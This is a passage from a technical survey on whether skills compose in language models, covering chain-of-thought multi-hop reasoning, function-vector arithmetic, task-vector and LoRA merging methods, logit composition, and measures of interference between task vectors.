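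When a model writes out its reasoning (chain of thought), a forecast doesn't need the union of the two steps' circuits, because the text carries the result of the first step to the second. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it can read "Hay" from the text, and its lower layers can look up where Hay was born just as they do for a single question. The two steps run in separate passes through the network, so each circuit gets the kind of input on which a researcher would have found it.

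When a model can write out its reasoning, the product of its step accuracies is a reasonable forecast. Opus 4.5 gets 99.7% on single steps, so it should get about 99.4% on two steps and 98.8% on four. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% across all of Greenblatt's chained questions, which is slightly below the forecast but far above the scores of models that had to answer immediately.

Even so, some of the gap remains. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still failed on 18% and 31% of the examples whose steps they got right, and the models that fell short of the product in Hosseini and colleagues' study also wrote out their work. A model that reasons in writing also has to decide which steps the question needs, put them in order and carry each result forward without error. Prompts that ask for one step at a time require none of this, so the circuits found on them need not include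 it.

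## Adding and subtracting function vectors

The models in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study had to infer each task from ten solved examples. A model that does this must carry some record of the task in its activations. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted such a record as a single vector, which they called a function vector. When they added it to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model often still did the task. They also tested whether adding and subtracting the function vectors for simple tasks would give a working vector for a composite one.

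Adding or subtracting a function vector leaves the whole model active, unlike running only a union of circuits, so the model still has every component it might need for the composite task, including any that connect the steps.

### Building the vector

Todd and colleagues did much of their work on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 448 attention heads. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain solved examples of one task, such as giving a word's opposite. Keep the prompts it gets right, and average each head's output at the last position.
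2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show any rule and the model does worse.
3. During a run on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and keep the ten heads with the largest averages.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task. The same ten heads serve every task. In GPT-J, the most influential one raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.05 on average.

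The researchers then added the vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions it got right with examples. Adding a vector made by averaging the whole state of a layer, instead of selecting heads, gave only 9.5%.

The vector doesn't seem to produce the answer by itself. Adding it in late layers had almost no effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow. The vector for opposites also works in both directions, so it can't simply shift one word's representation to another's. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", then adding it twice would change nothing, and v would have to be zero.

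### Completing the parallelogram

Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Two choices define four tasks:

| | Copy the item | Name its capital |
|---|---|---|
| First item | Italy | Rome |
| Last item | France | Paris |

Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for three of these tasks and calculated the fourth:

v*(last, capital) = v(first, capital) + v(last, copy) − v(first, copy)

Suppose that each vector is the sum of a part *s* that all the tasks share, a part for the item and a part for the operation. The calculation then becomes

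(s + first + capital) + (s + last + copy) − (s + first + copy) = s + last + capital

The subtraction removes "first" and "copy" and leaves a single *s*. The result is exact only if no part of the vector is specific to one pairing, such as "last" with "capital".

The best-known calculation of this kind is king − man + woman ≈ queen, which uses word vectors. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the usual scoring method is lenient because it excludes the three input words when finding the word nearest to the result. Researchers can test a function vector more strictly by adding it to the model and seeing what the model does.

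This is a forecast in the strict sense, since nobody used an example of "capital of the last item" to build the composed vector. It predicts only which task the model will do, though, not how accurately. Todd and colleagues tried it with eight operations on the last item of a list. "Direct" means a vector extracted from examples of the composite itself (accuracy in %):

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J, examples | GPT-J, direct | GPT-J, composed | Llama 2 70B, examples | Llama 2 70B, direct | Llama 2 70B, composed |
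|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75 | 76 | 95 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Capitalise it | 91 | 64 | 76 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Name the country's capital | 32 | 15 | 60 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Name the product's maker | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 34 |
| Put it in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Make it plural | 90 | 28 | 29 | 98 | 69 | 69 |
| Give its opposite | 25 | 2 | 7 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
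| Translate it into French | 45 | 16 | 6 | 84 | 13 | 17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the direct one on seven of the eight tasks, although the margin for plurals was one point. On three tasks, it also beat prompting with ten examples. The most striking case was capitals, where it scored 60%, against 32% with the examples. Because GPT-J often failed at this composite even with examples, a vector extracted from such prompts may represent the task poorly, while the vectors for the simpler tasks represent those tasks better. Composition failed almost completely on opposites and French, and did badly on the past tense and plurals, which GPT-J gets about 90% right with examples.

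Success on a task in one model doesn't reliably carry over to another. In Llama 2 13B, the composed vector scored 37% on capitals, compared with 73% for the direct vector.

The arithmetic worked very well in Llama 2 70B, the largest model. The composed and direct vectors never differed by more than eight points, and the average difference was under three, compared with about 14 in GPT-J. The composed vector failed on French, but so did the direct vector, even though the model got 84% when given examples. The problem with French is therefore fitting the task into one vector rather than the addition.

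The composed vector is a much weaker predictor of what the model can do with examples. Its accuracy differed from the accuracy with examples by an average of 31 points in GPT-J, 37 in Llama 2 13B and 19 in Llama 2 70B. The arithmetic gave no advance indication that the composed vector would work for capitals in GPT-J but not for French.

### Sums of attributes in pictures

These results date from 2023. Later studies have mostly tried other kinds of arithmetic instead of repeating the eight tasks on newer models. Many use a simpler vector, the model's whole hidden state at the last position, which comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). It is usually called a "task vector", but that term also refers to changes in a model's weights, so "hidden-state vector" is clearer here.

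Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, extracted hidden-state vectors for questions about one attribute of an object, such as colour or material. They added two of these vectors and tested the sum on questions about both attributes. As a control, they added randomly chosen attribute vectors. In IDEFICS-8B, a model that handles images and text, the sums averaged 67% over ten pairs of attributes in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes. Vectors extracted from two-attribute questions got 69% and the random sums got 39%. Sums of three vectors got 96% for colour, size and material, but only 52% for shape, colour and position.

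The other two models did much worse on CLEVR. These are averages over the five pairs that all three models attempted (accuracy in %):

| Model | Three examples | Direct vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | 80 | 73 | 70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69 | 42 | 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56 | 64 | 21 |

On GQA, which uses real photographs, the sums worked in all three models, at 60 to 65%. The conclusion that these vectors are additive is too general, because it holds on both datasets for only one model and just on GQA for the other two.

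Cosine similarity between the summed and direct vectors would have been a misleading guide to whether the sums worked. On CLEVR, it was 0.85 to 0.90 in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, higher than the 0.74 to 0.83 in IDEFICS, where the sums worked. Vector similarity, like circuit overlap, is a poor substitute for testing the combination on the task.

Training the vectors may help. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that linear combinations of fine-tuned function vectors can solve analogies involving word relations that the training didn't cover, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Spatial Relations* (2025) reports the same for spatial relations in images.

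### Mappings that don't fit in one vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a hidden-state vector acts like a single solved example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the model's answer to a query *q* is then

answer = y · (x · q)

where *x* and *y* are the blended example's input and output. The answer always points along *y*, and the query can change only its length and sign. Now suppose the task has to work both ways, turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both answers lie along the same line, so the vectors for "a" and "A" must be multiples of each other. If "A" is *c* times "a", applying the task twice multiplies "a" by *c*², which must equal 1. The two vectors are therefore either identical or exact opposites.

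Dong and colleagues tested two-way tasks in Llama-7B (accuracy in %):

| Task | Vector, one way | Vector, the other way | Vector, both ways mixed | Examples, both ways mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 55 | 100 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 51 | 76 |
| Present and past tense | 91 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Opposites | – | – | 73 | 83 |

Letter case is the clearest result because the model did the task perfectly when given examples, but with the vector it found the right letter and couldn't reliably choose the case. The theory allows opposites as an exception if a word's vector is roughly the negative of its opposite's. But the theory can't be literally true of language models, because an answer that always points along *y* would also rule out naming different capitals for different countries, which these vectors can make a model do. The theory is therefore more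 useful as a hint about which tasks will fail than as a proof. Dong and colleagues also tested hidden-state vectors, not the sums of selected heads that Todd and colleagues used.

A simpler explanation is that a fixed vector adds the same thing whatever the query, while switching case requires different operations for uppercase and lowercase letters. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this, finding that no fixed vector can capture how the effect of examples varies between queries, and that calculating the vector from the query gives better results. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,096 varied tasks and found that complex tasks rely on several subtask-specific vectors.

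### Checking the ingredients

The parallelogram also assumes that all three starting vectors represent what their names suggest. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. If all three vectors come from the same format, the subtraction leaves one copy of the format part, like *s* above. If "copy the first item" came from multiple-choice prompts and the other two vectors didn't, the format parts would not cancel.

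A function vector can also represent the wrong task. *The imposters among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes function vectors for moving a month forward by *k* months in Llama-3.2-3B. When the examples covered all 12 months, the vectors mostly did this. When they covered only September to December, 95% of the model's outputs were a month next to the one in the question, whatever *k* was. These vectors still passed the usual checks. They were nearly identical when extracted from separate halves of the prompts, and vectors of this kind raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, partly because a neighbouring month is the right answer when *k* is 1 or 11. Even if a parallelogram built from them were exact, it would combine vectors for the wrong task. The experiment covers only one model and one family of tasks, but the problem is easy to check for by looking at which wrong answers a vector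 produces before adding it to anything.

### Why features add and sequences don't

A sum of vectors, like a union of circuits, ignores order, since v(f) + v(g) = v(g) + v(f). This doesn't matter when a task is a set of independent choices, such as which item and which operation. It also doesn't matter in Todd and colleagues' eight composites, because the two steps in each give the same result in either order. For example, given a list of five countries ending in France, picking the last country and then naming its capital gives Paris, as does naming all five capitals and then picking the last. Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may use complementary mechanisms. If so, each part of the summed vector could control one mechanism without affecting the other.

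Most chains of functions depend on order. Adding 100 to 922 and then doubling gives 2044, while doubling first gives 1944. The sum of the "add 100" and "double" vectors is the same for both tasks, so with the same prompt it can produce the right answer for at most one of them. Doing only one step would give 1022 or 1844, so the answer would show which steps the model applied and in what order.

Evidence from outside language models suggests that order isn't the only problem. *Func-JEPA* (2026) trained a network to represent mathematical functions as vectors, then tried to predict the vector for h(g(x)) from the vector for g. For each outer function h, it fitted a separate map and tested it on about 3,000 new inner functions. Linear maps, which are more flexible than adding a fixed vector, found the right composition at most 19.6% of the time. Nonlinear maps found it 57 to 92% of the time.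 The vectors therefore held enough information to predict many compositions, but the linear maps usually failed to extract it.

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) replaces the vectors with conceptors, which are matrices that describe the whole region a task's activations occupy and can be combined with operations like "and" and "or". On composites such as giving a word's opposite in French, combined conceptors did better than averaged vectors. This comparison may favour conceptors, because they have more settings to tune. In a similar comparison on single tasks, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports searching 24 combinations of settings per layer for conceptors and only one for added vectors.

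Examples in a prompt can confuse models in a related way. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave models five examples of a composite task and then added examples of its simple parts, which sometimes lowered accuracy on the composite task. Performance improved when the prompt matched each example to the step it illustrated, information that a sum of vectors leaves out.

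## Adding fine-tuned weight changes and merging models

Function vectors change a model's activations but not its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and researchers can add and subtract those changes too. This produces a new set of weights, so the merged model may be able to do things that no subnetwork of the original model could. Most of the research tests whether one merged model can keep several old skills, and only a little tests whether it gains a skill that combines them.

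### Arithmetic on weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. They use it in three ways, where θ₀ is the starting model and λ is a scaling factor that they choose on held-out data:

- Addition, to do both A and B: θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B)
- Negation, to forget A: θ₀ − λτ_A
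- Analogy, to do D when A is to B as C is to D: θ₀ + λ(τ_C + τ_B − τ_A)

Take a model with only two weights, and let λ be 1:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| τ_A | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| τ_B | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Model for A and B | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Model without A | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and handwritten digits. Models built from the sum of two vectors kept 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy on average, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) reports lower figures for the eight-task sum, 76.5% in the smallest CLIP model and 88.8% in the largest. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports similar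 figures for CLIP, and 85 to 91% for T5 language models.

Subtracting a task vector, called negation, is the counterpart of removing a circuit. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting a task's vector cut accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

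Analogies come closest to predicting behaviour on an unseen task. To classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the researchers took the vector for classifying Yelp reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text and subtracted one from unlabelled Yelp text. This raised T5-base's accuracy from 90.8% with Yelp training alone to 92.7%, close to the 93.2% it reached when trained on labelled Amazon reviews. T5-large gained only 0.4 points, and 0.1 points when Yelp was the target.

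These methods require a shared starting model. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes, so two networks trained separately may have equivalent units in different positions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuning from one starting point preserves the order. Combining circuits has the same requirement, because two masks can be joined only if they refer to the same list of components.

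### Why the sum works at all

The effects of two weight changes don't usually add up. Suppose the two-weight model outputs the product of its weights. The last column replaces the model with its tangent, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

| Weights | Output | Change in output | Change in the tangent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.00 | – | – |
| With τ_A | 2.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
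| With τ_B | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| With both | 3.60 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

The separate changes add up to 1.41, so the other 0.19 comes from the two vectors acting together. In the tangent model, the changes add exactly.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested CLIP and rejected the theory that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that fine-tuned models behave like their tangents. Replacing the models with their tangents clearly lowered accuracy. But when they fine-tuned the tangent model itself, the sum of eight vectors worked better. In the smallest CLIP model, the sum kept 85.4% of the specialists' accuracy instead of 76.5%, and average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.5%. Negation also improved, cutting accuracy on the target tasks to 10.9% instead of 24.0%.

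Exact addition isn't enough, though. If an input belongs to task A, any effect of τ_B on it is unwelcome, even one that adds neatly. What task arithmetic needs is a property that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement:

- If x is an input for A, f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_A)
- If x is an input for B, f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀ + τ_B)
- If x is an input for neither, f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) = f(x; θ₀)

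One way to measure how far a model falls short is to count the predictions on each task that change when the other task's vector is added. In CLIP, few predictions changed when the scaling factors were small, but many did when the factors exceeded 1. This fits the observation that the best λ is usually below 1.

The definition of weight disentanglement assumes that no input belongs to both tasks. If a composite's inputs do belong to both, the definition doesn't apply. If they belong to neither, a perfectly disentangled model would treat them as if it had never been fine-tuned. Weight disentanglement therefore explains how a model can keep two skills separate, but it gives no reason to expect the model to combine them.

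The source of the property is less clear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found it in pretrained models but not in models with random weights, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls its origin in pretraining an open question. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that one condition is sufficient for it. That condition also makes weight vectors orthogonal, so the study adds a training term that encourages orthogonality, which improves several merging methods.

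*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) relates task vectors to gradients. After a single training step on all of a task's data, the task vector is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the task's loss. Adding two such vectors gives exactly the same weight change as one step of joint training on both tasks. With more steps, each model's gradients are computed at different weights, so the sum only approximates joint training.

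### Opposing changes

Two tasks may need to move the same weight in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, found such conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew. Their method keeps the largest 20% of each task's changes and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

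Suppose three tasks change a weight by +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1. The plain average is +0.1, which is far from both of the larger changes. If the first step removes the +0.1, the other two add up to +0.2, so the sign is positive and the merged change is +0.6, the only remaining positive change.

These are the average accuracies (in %) when Yadav and colleagues tuned both methods on held-out data:

| Model | Specialists | One model trained on all tasks | Task arithmetic | TIES |
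|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, language tasks | 88.8 | 88.1 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Smaller CLIP model, image tasks | 90.5 | 88.9 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| Larger CLIP model, image tasks | 94.2 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

The jointly trained models perform nearly as well as the specialists, so a single network has enough capacity for all the tasks. Merged models still score 7 to 15 points lower than jointly trained ones, even with TIES.

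### Unions and intersections of task vectors

Masks over task vectors can be combined with the same set operations as circuits. Unlike with circuits, the weights outside the mask return to their pretrained values, so the whole model keeps running.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, start from the sum of all the task vectors and ask which weights each task needs. Their mask keeps a weight for task t if

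|τ_t| ≥ λ_t × |sum of the other tasks' changes|

Suppose three tasks change a weight by +0.6, −0.4 and +0.1, and λ_t = 1. The weight is kept for the first task, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. It is dropped for the second, because 0.4 is less than 0.7, and for the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2.

Applying a task's mask to the summed vector restored about 99% of the specialist's accuracy. This held even for 20 image tasks in the smallest CLIP model, where the plain sum kept only 67%. Adding the vectors therefore doesn't erase the information needed for each task. However, someone has to choose the right mask for every input, and a composite input has no mask of its own.

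In a control experiment from the same study, the researchers fine-tuned a separate random eighth of the weights for each of eight tasks, so no two task vectors shared a weight. Adding these task vectors together gave a model that kept 76.6% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. An IoU of zero therefore did not reduce interference. Changes to separate weights can still interfere because they all affect the activations that the other tasks' weights receive. Two circuits with no shared components could interfere in the same way.

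To improve the merge, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues keep a weight only if at least k tasks' masks include it. Setting k to 1 gives the union of the masks, and setting it to the number of tasks gives their intersection. They mostly use k = 2, which drops weights that are in no mask ("catastrophic" weights) or in only one ("selfish" weights). On 20 image tasks in the largest CLIP model, this raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 74.0% to 78.9% and that of TIES from 75.7% to 76.8%. The specialists averaged 94.7%, and the model without fine-tuning got 65.1%. In the smallest model, the rule raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 60.6% to 65.4% but slightly lowered that of TIES, which did best with k = 1.

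Deleting selfish weights can raise average accuracy because each one helps a single task but disturbs 19 others. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a composite of two skills, where k = 2 keeps only the intersection and would throw away everything specific to either skill. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) still applies the idea to mixtures of many tasks, combining consensus masks with repeated merging.

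In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) learn each mask separately before merging. They minimise the task's loss plus a penalty on the mask's size, much as Mondorf and colleagues did for circuits. A mask learned from 64 labelled examples and covering 1% of the weights recovered 99% of the fully fine-tuned model's performance. They then take the union of the masked vectors and average the changes where masks overlap.

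Most pairs of masks had an IoU below 5%, although two random masks of this size would have an IoU of only about 0.5%. The masks for four tasks that involved judging whether a text is positive or negative overlapped more, and the changes to their shared weights pointed in almost the same direction. This agreement in direction is better evidence of a shared skill than overlap alone.

| Method | 12 language tasks (%) | 8 image tasks (%) |
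|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Task arithmetic, k = 2 | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| TIES | 62.1 | 73.6 |

He and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overlap, but the control with separate eighths of the weights makes that explanation doubtful. The total amount of change may matter more. The eight image masks together altered only about 7% of the model's weights, whereas the eight tasks in the control could together alter all of them. A fair test would hold the total constant and vary only the overlap.

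### Gaining a skill that neither model has

All the merges so far were tested on skills that the specialists already had. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested merged models on tasks that need two separately trained skills at once.

Their main test used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to write a short program that computes the answer, so it needed to understand the problem and to code. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B with LoRA, once on mathematics and once on code. They then combined the two low-rank additions in each layer:

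change in weights = α₁ × mathematics addition + α₂ × code addition

They learned α₁ and α₂ for each layer from a small sample of the two original training sets, with no GSM-Hard problems in it. These are the results:

| Model | Accuracy on GSM-Hard (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.9 |
| Trained on code | 8.0 |
| Trained on mathematics | 14.2 |
| Trained on both datasets together | 18.8 |
| Merged | 21.1 |

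Code training adds 2.1 points and mathematics training adds 8.3, so adding both gains to the base score would predict 16.3%. The merged model scored almost five points higher than that. It also beat joint training, which TIES failed to do. This is the best evidence in this area that merging can produce a composite skill.

Prabhakar and colleagues go further and argue that at least 5% of the problems must be ones that neither specialist could solve. Their argument depends on the assumption that both specialists still solved every problem the original model solved. Without it, the two specialists could have solved up to 22.2% of the problems between them, more than the merged model did. Comparing the lists of problems each model solved would show whether the claim is correct.

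Some of the gain may also come from the merged models following the format more reliably. Every prompt included eight worked examples of solving problems with code, but the jointly trained model sometimes failed to write a program. The merged models wrote a program more than 99% of the time. A Python interpreter then did the arithmetic, so the model never had to combine two computations in a single pass.

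Other combinations gave mixed results. The merge was the best method for answering biomedical questions from a passage, where one model had trained on textbooks and the other on reading comprehension. The researchers also trained models on different formats of one task and tested the merges on new formats. Merging the models for formats 1 and 4 worked well, but every merge for formats 2 and 4 failed. With three formats, all the merging methods did worse than joint training. The study did not provide a way to predict which merges would succeed.

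Later work has also merged models to solve mathematics problems in another language, such as Japanese. Crisostomi does this with an evolutionary search, which tries many merges and keeps those that score best on the composite task. The result therefore isn't a prediction from the parts alone.

### Specialists that merge well

How well a specialist model merges can depend more on how it was trained than on how good it is. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of training in *No Task Vector Is an Island*. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward when its finished answer passes a check. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher gives feedback on every token. The teachers were the specialists trained with reinforcement learning.

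The researchers merged three specialists in SmolLM3-3B and five in Qwen3-4B, using four merging rules. The distilled specialists were weaker by themselves, but their merges had the higher average in seven of the eight comparisons. With TIES, these were the average scores (in %):

| Model and training | Specialists | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, reinforcement learning | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| SmolLM3, distillation | 30.3 | 32.7 |
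| Qwen3, reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3, distillation | 56.2 | 56.2 |

The merged models differ by less than a point, and the averages of three runs don't establish that the differences are significant. The averages also don't show large changes in individual areas. In the Qwen3 merge from reinforcement learning, the science score fell from 45.0% to 37.4%, while the coding score rose from 37.5% to 41.2%.

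Merging a student with its own teacher sometimes produced a model that scored higher than both. On coding, Qwen3's teacher scored 37.5%, its student 37.2% and their TIES merge 41.2%. The gain might come from size alone, because the sum of two weight-change vectors is a larger change than either one. Zhou, Han and colleagues tested this in SmolLM3 by stretching each vector to the length of the sum. The sum still scored about two points higher on coding than either stretched vector, which suggests that the two directions contribute something different.

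The distilled vectors overlapped less. The average IoU between the 10% of MLP channels that changed most for each task was 0.11 for distillation and 0.15 for reinforcement learning. But after merging, the distilled changes kept their direction better than the reinforcement learning changes for coding, science and agent tasks, and worse for mathematics and following instructions, so lower overlap again doesn't reliably mean less interference. The study tested each skill only on its own benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether distilled specialists also combine better on composite tasks.

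### Adding scores instead of weights

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, leave the weights alone and combine the models' predictions for the next token. If p₀ is the starting model's probability for a token, and p₁ and p₂ are the specialists', the combined score is

score = p₀ × (p₁ / p₀) × (p₂ / p₀)

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores over all tokens gives probabilities. Written in logarithms, the rule has the same form as task arithmetic: log p₀ + (log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₂ − log p₀).

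Suppose the starting model gives two tokens equal probability, and the first specialist gives them 80% and 20%. If the second specialist gives the same probabilities as the starting model, its ratio is 1 and the result is 80% and 20%, the same as the first specialist's. If both specialists give 80% and 20%, the result is 94% and 6%, which is more confident than either specialist.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the rule works when at most one specialist differs from the starting model at each step, and the text so far determines which one. The combined model then uses the right specialist at every step. Unlike weight disentanglement, this result covers some true composites, such as their example of a proof that uses two trigonometric identities at different points. The written proof carries the result of one step to the next, as a model's written reasoning does.

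The assumptions are demanding. A specialist in the first identity must behave exactly like the starting model when that identity isn't needed, even in a half-finished proof that already uses the second identity, which it may never have seen in training. The theorem also excludes tasks that apply two skills to the same token. If one specialist turns "cat" into "CAT" and another translates it into French as "chat", neither one's training favours "CHAT".

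For a linear network, adding weight changes is equivalent to adding output changes. If each specialist also changes a different set of outputs, the merged network matches each specialist on its own set. Real language models aren't linear, so Kumar and colleagues rely on weight disentanglement instead. The theory therefore suggests why merging weights might work, but it doesn't guarantee that a merged model's behaviour will match the combined predictions.

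They tested the rule with versions of Gemma 2 2B specialised in mathematics and coding (accuracy in %):

| Benchmark | Starting model | Coding specialist | Mathematics specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

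On GSM8K, the combination lost nine points, although the coding specialist scored the same as the starting model. This is possible because the rule works with the models' predictions, which can differ even when their accuracy is equal. On HumanEval+, the combination beat both specialists, perhaps because the mathematics specialist had also become better at coding. These benchmarks test the two skills separately, and GSM-Hard would have been a natural test of both together. When Kumar and colleagues combined more than two specialists, text quality fell sharply because the models became unstable around the point where an answer should end.

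## Measuring when two task vectors interfere

Kumar and colleagues combined specialists by adding their scores for the next token. If two task vectors don't affect each other, the merged model's scores should match that sum. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) used the sum to measure interference. They also predicted which pairs would interfere most before training some of the models involved, which none of the circuit-union studies did.

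### A forecast with no interaction

Zhu and colleagues built models with the weights θ₀ + ατ_A + βτ_B, where τ_A and τ_B are the two task vectors and α and β each take seven values from 0 to 1.2. Of the 49 models in this grid, one is the starting model, 12 contain only one of the vectors, and 36 contain both. Setting α and β to 1 gives ordinary task arithmetic with no rescaling.

They compared each of the 36 merged models with a forecast made from three others:

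forecast scores = scores with αA alone + scores with βB alone − scores of the starting model

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, X, Y and Z. A standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

| | Scores for X, Y, Z | Probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2, 0, 0 | 79, 11, 11 |
| With A | 2, 2, 0 | 47, 47, 6 |
| With B | 1, 0, 1 | 42, 16, 42 |
| Forecast for both | 1, 2, 1 | 21, 58, 21 |
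| Merged model | 1, 2, 0 | 24, 67, 9 |

B alone raises the score of Z by one point, but this increase disappears in the merged model, so the forecast gives Z too much probability. The forecast uses the model with exactly α of A, which already accounts for any curvature in A's own effect, so only effects that appear when the vectors are combined count as interaction.

The researchers measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69. They then calculated

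interaction ratio = (average distance from merged model to forecast) / (average distance from merged model to starting model)

In the example, the distances are 0.0149 and 0.188, so the ratio is 7.9%. Zhu and colleagues averaged each distance over 60 prompts and the 36 merged models before dividing, so that prompts on which the merged model hardly changed couldn't dominate the result. In the main analysis, they also rescaled the task vectors to the same length, because a short vector can look more additive just by keeping the model close to its starting point.

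### One code vector, two partners

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 3,000 examples per task and with three random seeds. Zhu and colleagues merged the code vector once with a vector for mathematics and once with a vector for safe responses. The difference between the two ratios is the contrast:

| Prompts | Code + mathematics (%) | Code + safety (%) | Contrast (points) |
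|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 | +6.0 |
| Instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 | +7.6 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 | +2.0 |
| Mathematics | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |

The same merged models differ clearly on code prompts and not at all on mathematics prompts, so there is no single answer to how much two task vectors interfere. (The contrast on safety prompts is also compatible with zero.)

The result for mathematics depends on dividing the interaction by how far the merged model moved from the starting model. On mathematics prompts, the interaction was 2.4 times as large with safety as with mathematics, but the movement was also 2.3 times as large. On code prompts, the interaction was 4.7 times as large and the movement only 1.4 times as large.

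The researchers chose this contrast after seeing results from the 1.5B model, then committed to it before testing four other settings: smaller and larger Qwen models, full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, and Llama-3.1-8B. On code and instruction prompts, the contrast was positive for every seed in all four settings, with averages between +3.0 and +10.6 points.

To give the ratio a scale, they also merged the code vector with a random direction and with a second code vector from a different seed. These are the ratios on code prompts:

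| Merged with the code vector | Interaction ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | 0.4 |
| Mathematics | 2.5 |
| Safety | 8.5 |
| Code again | 9.3 |

Two vectors for the same task scored highest, though Zhu and colleagues had expected them to score near the bottom. Merging them roughly doubles the change to the weights in one direction, which doesn't usually double the effect. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove that two tasks conflict. The ratio also has no sign, so a merged model that did better than the sum of its parts could score as high as one that did worse.

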